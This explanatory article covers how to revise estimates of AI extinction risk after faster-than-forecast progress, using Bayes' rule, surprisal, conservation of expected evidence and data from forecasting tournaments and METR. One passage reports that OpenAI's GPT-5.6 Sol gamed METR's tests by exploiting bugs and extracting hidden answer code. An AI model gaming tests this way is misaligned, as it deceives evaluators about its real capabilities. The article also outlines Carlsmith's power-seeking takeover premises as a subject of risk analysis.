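# How to revise an estimate of AI extinction risk when AI progress is faster than forecast

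## What is being estimated, and how evidence changes a probability

An estimate of AI extinction risk is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction. People who make such estimates usually also have a view on how fast AI will improve. When it improves faster than they forecast, they have to decide whether and how to revise their risk estimate.

Suppose that some years ago a forecaster put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% and expected AI systems to improve at a moderate pace. The systems have improved faster than that, and the forecaster now says the risk is "significantly higher". That may be right, but to judge it we would need to know exactly what outcome the 5% referred to and by what year, how likely the forecaster had thought fast progress was, and how much more dangerous they think it is than moderate progress.

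Giving a probability seems worthwhile even when it is a rough guess, though some people doubt this. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls his own figure of about 5% "highly-unstable" but publishes it because a phrase like "significant risk" would communicate his view less well and make productive disagreement harder. The rules of probability apply even if the number isn't a measurement, because they govern how a person's beliefs fit together, including how the probabilities they hold before news arrives commit them to particular probabilities afterward.

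### The forecast, the conditional risk and the overall estimate

The forecaster in the example holds three quantities, and talk about AI risk often runs them together.

The capability forecast is the set of probabilities that the forecaster gave to different rates of AI progress. A simple version divides 100% among a few speed scenarios, such as slow, medium and fast. Making this forecast requires no opinion about extinction. The conditional risk is the probability of extinction if a given speed scenario is true. The risk estimate is the overall probability of extinction, the 5%. It equals the average of the conditional risks, weighted by each scenario's probability in the capability forecast.

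Forecasters have estimated conditional risks of this kind, though for a less severe outcome than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a standing panel of AI experts, conducted in May and June 2026. The experts considered a slow scenario, in which AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

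Both figures are conditional risks, so an overall estimate also depends on how likely each world is. Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures and, for simplicity, assumes that one of the two worlds must occur. If they give the rapid world a probability of 20%, their overall estimate is 3.6%. If they give it 80%, the estimate is 8.4%. Their estimate can therefore rise from 3.6% to 8.4% even if they think rapid AI is no more dangerous than they did before. The conditional risks can also rise while the capability forecast stays the same, for example if a promising safety technique fails.

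Carlsmith's estimate shows the same division inside a longer argument. He breaks the path to disaster into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The first premise forecasts that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, can make and carry out plans, and understand what power would do for them. The other five concern what follows if such systems become possible: developers have strong incentives to build them; systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; some deployed systems seek power and do great damage; the problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power; and that loss is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six probabilities gave about 5% in April 2021. In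 May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He did not revise the individual premises, so a reader cannot tell whether he had come to think such systems were more likely, more dangerous, or both.

### Which outcome, and by when

People often use p(doom) to mean their best guess at the overall probability that AI brings about "doom". Axios points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

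Human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment are different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. It defines irreversible collapse as the permanent loss of humanity's capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization, though people may survive. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and every realistic way of regaining it, though people may be healthy and materially comfortable.

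Philosophers use a wider term, existential catastrophe, for extinction and outcomes that might be about as bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that controls the whole world for ever. She adds that humanity will certainly die out at some point, if only with the heat death of the universe, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature.

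"Catastrophe" on its own often refers to a death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it. At the present world population, that means over 800 million deaths, but it could leave about seven billion people alive.

This matters because the figure of 5% has been given for at least three different events. Carlsmith gave 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that seek power, excluding other dangers from AI. The median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave 5% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no date. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 5% for a catastrophe by 2050, assuming rapid progress.

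Nobody can rank these outcomes by severity. The panel would count an AI-related pandemic that killed 15% of humanity, but the surveyed researchers would not if the survivors recovered. A permanent loss of control without any deaths would count only for the researchers. A forecaster who gave 5% for extinction and now gives 10% for "doom" may not have changed their mind, because "doom" can include outcomes other than extinction.

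*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this survey question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Comparing last year's median with this year's mean would therefore show a roughly threefold rise even if no one's estimate had changed.

An estimate of extinction risk depends on the date it runs to as much as on the outcome it covers. In the rapid-progress scenario, the panel's median expert put the probability of catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The tenfold increase comes from the later deadline alone, because the experts, the outcome and the assumption about progress are the same for all three figures.

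A dated estimate is the risk by a stated year, while an eventual estimate is the risk over all future time, so it can never be lower than a dated estimate of the same event. Humanity is certain to go extinct from some cause eventually, so an eventual estimate is meaningful only for a specific cause, which here is AI. A person can consistently hold a low dated estimate and a high eventual one. A commenter on the forum post *stop talking about p doom* describes people who think that current language models will not lead to human-level AI, but that whatever does will be hard to align with human aims. Such people may give doom a low probability before 2030 and a high one before 2100.

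Many published estimates give no date by which the event would happen, a problem *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes in a list of expert estimates ranging from 10% to 99.9%. Others cover a period that starts when the estimate is made, so "within the next ten years" meant by 2032 in an estimate from 2022. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. That decade ends in 2036. To compare an old estimate with a new one, the forecaster has to restate both for the same event and the same end year.

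### Odds, the likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

Once the forecaster has fixed the outcome and the date, they can calculate the effect of the news using conditional probabilities. P(extinction | fast) is the probability of extinction given that progress is fast, where the vertical bar means "given that". It can differ greatly from P(fast | extinction), the probability of fast progress given that extinction will happen.

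The forecaster's starting beliefs can be represented as 1,000 equally probable futures. AI causes extinction by the chosen date in 50 of them, which is the 5%. In this example, progress is fast in 60% of the futures that end in extinction and in 20% of those that do not. These percentages are invented.

| | Fast progress | Slower progress | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 30 | 20 | 50 |
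| No extinction | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| All futures | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The bottom row gives the capability forecast, which is 22% for fast progress and 78% for slower progress. The right-hand column gives the risk estimate of 5%. The two middle columns give the conditional risks, which are 30 out of 220, or 13.6%, if progress is fast and 20 out of 780, or 2.6%, if it is slower.

Now the forecaster learns that progress is fast. The 780 slower futures drop out. Of the 220 that remain, 30 end in extinction, so the new risk estimate is 13.6%. This is simply the conditional risk that the forecaster already held for a fast world. (The old 5% was the average of 13.6% and 2.6%, weighted 22 to 78, as the rule of conservation of expected evidence requires.)

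Bayes' rule reaches the same result without the table. It works with odds, which compare the probability that something happens with the probability that it does not. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if extinction will happen than if it will not. Here that is 60% divided by 20%, which makes 3. The rule is then:

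new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 19 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 19. The corresponding probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 3 / (3 + 19) = 3/22, or 13.6%.

The rule follows from the way probabilities combine. The probability that extinction and fast progress both occur is P(extinction) × P(fast | extinction). The probability that fast progress occurs without extinction is P(no extinction) × P(fast | no extinction). Fast progress leaves only these two possibilities open, so the new odds are the one product divided by the other:

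P(extinction | fast) / P(no extinction | fast) = [P(extinction) / P(no extinction)] × [P(fast | extinction) / P(fast | no extinction)]

Multiplying the probability by 3, instead of the odds, is approximately right only when the probability is low. At 5% it gives 15%, close to the 14% that Bayes' rule gives. At 40% it gives 120%, which is impossible, while Bayes' rule gives 67%.

Fast progress is evidence for extinction only if it is more probable in futures that end in extinction than in futures that do not. People often consider only the futures that end in extinction. They find it easy to picture extinction following very fast progress and hard to picture it following slow progress, so they conclude that fast progress points to extinction. But suppose that progress is fast in all 50 futures that end in extinction and in 90% of the other 950. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.9,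 or about 1.1, and the estimate rises from 5% to 5.5%. If fast progress is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5%, however surprising the progress is. If fast progress is more common in the futures where humanity survives, the ratio is below 1 and the estimate should fall.

The 60% and the 20% can't be looked up, because no one has a sample of civilizations that built advanced AI. With such a sample, we could count how often progress was fast among those that went extinct and among those that survived. Without one, the ratio comes from the forecaster's own view of how speed affects danger, and much of the disagreement is about this ratio. Two people can agree about every test result from the same AI systems and still apply ratios of 3 and 1, without either making an arithmetic error.

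Two people who both start at 5% should revise differently if one expected fast progress and the other was surprised by it. The first had already counted most of the danger of a fast world in their 5%, while the second had counted only a little of it.

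## Measuring how far progress departed from the earlier forecast

Forecasters who say that AI has improved faster than they expected can measure the gap with surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave in advance to what happened. An outcome they gave a 50% chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, one they gave 25% has 2 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Surprisal applies only to the capability forecast, but it also limits how far the risk estimate can rise.

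To measure how far progress departed from the old forecast, the forecaster first writes down that forecast as a full probability distribution over capabilities and chooses which indicators of progress to check. They then calculate the probability, under the old forecast, of progress at least as fast as those indicators show, and take its logarithm. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes happen earlier, when the forecaster decides what the old forecast was and what to compare it with.

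### Recovering the old forecast

Few people wrote down a full distribution, but we can rebuild a rough one from a few dated probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If such AI arrived in 2027, the surprisal would be 2 bits. If it arrived in 2030, interpolating linearly between the first two dates would give a probability of about 36%, or 1.5 bits.

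A median alone is much less useful. We know only that the forecaster gave a 50% chance to anything faster, so a faster result carries at least 1 bit of surprise, but we can't tell whether it carries 1.1 bits or 6.

A scenario is harder still to use because it describes a single course of events. The best-known one is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows AI from 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group started writing. Lifland also thought a specific hypothesis was worth setting out in detail even if it was unlikely. Progress slower than the scenario may therefore match what some of its authors expected.

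Forecasters who didn't record their own probability distribution can use one from whoever they trusted at the time. *My AI Opinions*, for example, mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines, so that group's forecasts from the same date would be a reasonable substitute. Memory is a worse substitute, because people who know how things turned out tend to remember having expected it.

### Choosing the indicators

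A year of AI progress produces hundreds of numbers, and some will be surprising under any forecast. The forecaster should therefore choose the indicators before looking at the results. If the forecaster already knows the results, a list that someone else chose in advance is better.

One such list comes from an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

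| Indicator | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
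| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

AI progress far exceeded the forecast on Cybench and revenue but fell short of it on SWE-bench Verified, so someone who picked measures after the event could show either result. On the five benchmarks taken together, these forecasters were close to right.

### How finely to describe what happened

The surprisal of a result depends on how precisely we describe it. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance to a FrontierMath score between 40% and 50%, spread evenly over that range. If we describe the actual score of 40.7% as "between 40% and 50%", its surprisal is 3.3 bits. If we describe it as "between 40% and 41%", the probability drops to 1% and the surprisal rises to 6.6 bits, although the AI's performance is the same. With a fine enough scale, every result has a high surprisal for every forecaster.

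Comparing two forecasters on the same description avoids this problem. If a second forecaster gave 40% to the same range, their surprisals under the two descriptions would be 1.3 and 4.6 bits. Both are 2 bits lower than the first forecaster's, because the second forecaster gave the result four times the probability.

For a single forecaster, the usual method is to take the probability they gave to progress "at least this fast", which covers the actual result and anything faster. A result exactly on the forecaster's median then carries 1 bit, so 1 bit means no surprise and only the excess matters. When progress disappoints, the forecaster should use the probability of progress this slow or slower. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics,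 during 2025. None did. His forecast implied a 40% chance of that outcome, so it carried 1.3 bits in the slow direction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected a useful set of forecasts shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters worked through four stages designed to reward both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022.

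By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and four of those were about AI performance. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions on long texts). The fourth covered a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The bits are calculated from those probabilities.

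| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU score | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |
| Average probability | 9.7% (3.4 bits) | 24.6% (2.0 bits) |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four surprisals can be added only if the results are independent, meaning that learning one leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. They aren't independent, because a better language model usually does better at mathematics, exams and reading all at once. Adding the superforecasters' surprisals anyway would give 15 bits, a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and would suggest that their picture of AI was hopeless.

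In an invented example, a forecaster gives 20% to a fast world, in which each of four benchmarks has an 80% chance of passing some high mark, and 80% to a slower world, in which each has a 5% chance. Each benchmark then has a 20% chance of passing overall, so a pass carries 2.3 bits of surprise. If the four were independent, all of them passing would carry 9.3 bits. But the probability that all four pass is 0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.05⁴, or about 8.2%, which is 3.6 bits. The first pass raises the probability of the fast world from 20% to 80%, which makes the other passes much less surprising, and together they add only 1.3 bits.

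For the superforecasters, the joint surprisal must be at least 5.4 bits, because the probability of all four outcomes happening can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. If their beliefs linked the benchmarks positively, it was below 15 bits. The separate probabilities don't narrow the range further. Epoch AI found a similar link among the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. Scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise and fall with scores on the other three, perhaps because all five measure one underlying capability.

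The tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, but they don't seem to underrate new technology in general, since they were too optimistic about two other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually removed.

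Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two rules that need no expertise: assume nothing changes, or assume the current trend continues. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not beat the trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is weaker evidence for relying on trends in a fast-moving field like AI. Still, a forecaster who was surprised should check whether extending the trend available at the time would have been as far off.

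The tournament gives no support for trusting the least surprised forecasters more about extinction. Participants who had forecast well in the short run did not consistently hold higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks than those who had forecast badly. The correlations between short-run accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is only a modest test, since the 38 questions also covered energy, bioweapons and nuclear weapons, and few years had passed. A superforecaster who gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance has learned that their capability forecast was too slow. But given this result, they cannot conclude from their poor score alone that their risk estimate was too low, or that colleagues who forecast AI better have a better risk estimate. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom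 will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. A yes would carry 6.6 bits of surprise for the superforecasters, who gave it a 1% chance, and 3.5 bits for the experts, who gave it 9%.

### A worked example: METR's time horizons

Many forecasts of AI progress now refer to a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however quickly the model works.

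They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster rate at a doubling every four months. A forecaster in early 2025 could reasonably have chosen either, and the choice makes a large difference within a year. With a starting horizon of 60 minutes, the forecast is:

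horizon = 60 minutes × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

In a table published in January, METR (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a time horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about every seven months, it would have reached about 190 minutes by then. If it had doubled every 120 days, it would have reached about 440 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, or 720 minutes, which implies a doubling every 97 days.

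The measurement is very uncertain, although it seems to clearly support the faster forecast and to be a surprise even to the person who made it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for this model runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. David Rein of METR has called the measurement "extremely noisy". The four-month forecast of 440 minutes (7.3 hours) lies well inside the interval. The seven-month forecast of 190 minutes (3.2 hours) lies below it, but the starting point is also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes, the slower trend reaches 5.6 hours, just inside the model's interval.

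To calculate a surprisal, we also need to know how confident each forecaster was. Suppose one forecaster's median doubling time was 207 days and the other's was 120 days. Suppose also that each saw a 10% chance that the true figure was at least 42% below their median, and that their probabilities followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the probability each would have assigned to a doubling time at least as short as the one observed, for METR's central estimate and for the ends of its interval.

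| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time | Forecaster with 207-day median | Forecaster with 120-day median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 149 days | 22% (2.2 bits) | 69% (0.5 bits) |
| 12 hours | 97 days | 3.6% (4.8 bits) | 30% (1.7 bits) |
| 66 hours | 57 days | 0.1% (9.6 bits) | 4% (4.6 bits) |

The first forecaster should be somewhere between mildly surprised and astonished, and no one can say where without a better measurement. The second should be only slightly surprised on the central estimate. A forecast of METR's published figure, rather than of the model's true ability, should also have allowed for measurement error, which would have widened the distribution and made the 12 hours less surprising.

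The way METR measures time horizons has also changed. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated older models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. METR then corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 60-minute starting value predates that correction, while the 12 hours that Lee quotes in April came after it. A forecaster should score an old forecast on the old set of tasks where possible, or convert the forecast to the new set before scoring it.

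Later models have made the measure harder to use. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

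*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, extends to tasks that would take people far longer and to more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A forecaster who predicted software horizons may therefore have underestimated progress in coding but not in judgment, and the old measure covers only coding.

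### Faster and slower than forecast at the same time

In contrast to the Claude Opus 4.6 result, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress was slower than *AI 2027* forecast. It estimates that the quantitative measures advanced at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

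The 65% depends on how one combines the predictions and which version of the old forecast one uses to grade time horizons. The group averaged its predictions by category. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, mainly because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. Time-horizon progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in its original graph, which contained an error.

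Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, also got a low grade. AI Futures Project explains that it had set its starting estimate for early 2025 too high, before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. By late 2025, the project estimated uplift at about the level it had assumed for the start of the year. Much of the shortfall was a correction to the baseline, so it is weak evidence of whether AI was improving more slowly.

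The group's timelines lengthened during 2025. By the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The group has since shortened its timelines again. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo as expecting the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027 "after all".

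A METR report on Anthropic changed many minds that month. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, so AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.8 times. *AI 2027* projected that AI would speed up progress 1.9 times by the end of 2026, so on this measure the scenario no longer looks too fast.

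The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR had found most useful. METR also warns that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Another broad index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows much less acceleration. It comes from the research institute Epoch AI and combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The second rate is about 17% higher, so a forecaster who had extended the trend from late 2024 would have underestimated progress only slightly.

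Some of the difference comes from which models are counted. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data on Anthropic included three models more capable than any the public had seen. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. An unreleased model's abilities should not count as a surprise against a forecast about released models, though they may still be good evidence about what is coming.

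AI's performance on real work inside AI companies suggests slower progress than METR's time-horizon chart does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the agents still failed slightly more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, though METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart overestimate what AI can do in practice by a large and growing margin. Witkin had already objected in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks were unrealistic and its sample of human testers was small and biased.

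Naam is right that the benchmark tasks are tidier than real research, but his comparison cannot show how fast AI is improving, because OpenAI itself warns that staff may give agents different tasks as the agents get better. If the new tasks are harder, the success rate will understate the improvement. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, which is fast by most standards, even if it is slower than the forecasts Naam criticizes.

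The same METR report surprised some readers more than others. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, so a figure near 2 was well above his forecast. Mowshowitz himself made only minor changes, because he had already taken the companies' statements about their pace seriously. His *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that many of the people now shortening their timelines should have done so months earlier.

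## How much the estimate may change when progress was expected

Zvi Mowshowitz had little to revise after METR's report because he had already expected something like it. Likewise, progress that a forecaster thought likely should raise their estimate of extinction risk only a little, and probability theory sets an upper limit on the increase.

### Why today's estimate equals the average of later ones

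Extinction can happen after fast progress or after slower progress. The law of total probability adds the two cases together:

P(extinction) = P(fast) × P(extinction | fast) + P(slower) × P(extinction | slower)

The two conditional risks on the right are the estimates the forecaster will hold after learning how fast progress was. Today's estimate is therefore the average of the estimates the forecaster expects to hold later. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence.

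The possible rise in the estimate times its probability must then equal the possible fall times its probability, as *Conservation of Expected Evidence* on the Alignment Forum shows. In the earlier example of 1,000 futures, fast progress had a 22% probability and would raise the estimate by 8.6 points, from 5% to 13.6%. Slower progress had a 78% probability and would lower it by 2.4 points. Both products are about 1.9 points.

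Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that many people become much more worried whenever a company releases a better model, although they could have predicted that the models would get better. In his example, a forecaster sees an 80% chance that GPT-6, which did not exist at the time, will be "scary smart". The forecaster puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Today's estimate must then be:

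0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If the model turns out to be scary smart, the estimate rises 8 points, from 42% to 50%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls 32 points, to 10%. The forecaster may find the new model frightening and still revise the estimate only slightly, because the 42% already included an 80% chance that the model would be scary smart.

Carlsmith thinks people go wrong because they fail to imagine in advance how they will react. Someone who considers the question years ahead might put the risk at 20% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which averages 18%. Then the model arrives and they say 50%. A bettor who knew this habit could make money from it. Before the release, the person would agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe for $30, on the condition that the sale goes ahead only if the model is scary smart. They expect the ticket to be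 worth $20 to them in that case, so $30 looks like a good price. When the time comes, they think it is worth $50 and have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting the winnings.)

### Predicting the direction of a change

The rule is easy to misapply. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* opens with its author admitting to having used a wrong version of it for some time. A common error is to think that a rational person can never predict whether their estimate will go up or down. The Alignment Forum encourages this error by advising that anyone who can anticipate a change in a particular direction "should just go ahead and update now".

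Only the average change in an estimate has to be zero. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They have a 99% chance of becoming 1 point more confident and a 1% chance of becoming 99 points less confident. They will almost certainly become more confident, but they can't move to 100% in advance, because they might be wrong.

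Estimates should usually move toward what the forecaster already believes. A skeptic who puts the risk at 5% thinks the world is probably safe, and in a safe world most of the evidence should point to safety. The skeptic should therefore expect the estimate to drift down, with a small chance of a sharp rise. Carlsmith concludes that a skeptic who keeps getting more worried should treat this as a warning sign. His own 5% estimate in 2021 seemed to imply that the arguments for disaster would look weaker as the evidence came in, but he doubts he would have predicted this if asked.

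But some skeptics should expect to become more worried first. Carlsmith credits this example to the AI researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will pass a sign after a mile that tells you so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of dying is now 80% of 10%, or 8%. If you see no sign after a mile, the risk rises to 10%. You therefore have an 80% chance of raising your estimate by 2 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 8, though you will probably survive either way.

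Someone may likewise think that human-level AI will probably arrive by 2070 and will probably be safe. As its arrival becomes more certain, they should become somewhat more worried, and then less worried once the AI proves harmless. This holds only if they can't tell early on how dangerous the AI will be, just as you can't hear the size of the waterfall from a mile away. If early AI systems give clues, they should expect most of those clues to be reassuring.

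Those clues must be able to lower the estimate as well as raise it. Carlsmith recalls someone worried about AI saying in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. This breaks the rule, because if finding deceptive behavior in an AI system would raise the estimate, then a search that could have found it and didn't must lower the estimate, at least slightly.

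### The chance of ever becoming much more worried

Suppose a forecaster whose estimate is 5% thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be 10% or higher next year. Even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case, the later estimates would average at least 6%, which is more than 5%. So the 60% is too high, and it can be at most 50%.

The same argument works for any multiple. If today's estimate is p, and r is the probability that the later estimate will be at least x times as high, then the average later estimate is at least r × x × p. Since that average must equal p, r can be at most 1/x. A forecaster should therefore assign at most a 50% chance to the estimate doubling and at most a 10% chance to it growing tenfold.

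The limit also applies to the chance that the estimate ever reaches that level, even if it later falls. Suppose the forecaster stops revising when the estimate first reaches x times its present value. The expected change from any point onward is zero, so stopping does not change the average, and the calculation above still applies. Ramdas's *Proof of Ville's inequality* gives the formal argument for this theorem, which dates from 1939.

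For very low estimates, this is a severe restriction. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%, and at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. Yet it's easy to imagine such a person trying an impressive new model and feeling that the risk might be 1% after all. (Thorstad later called his figure too generous, and doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense.)

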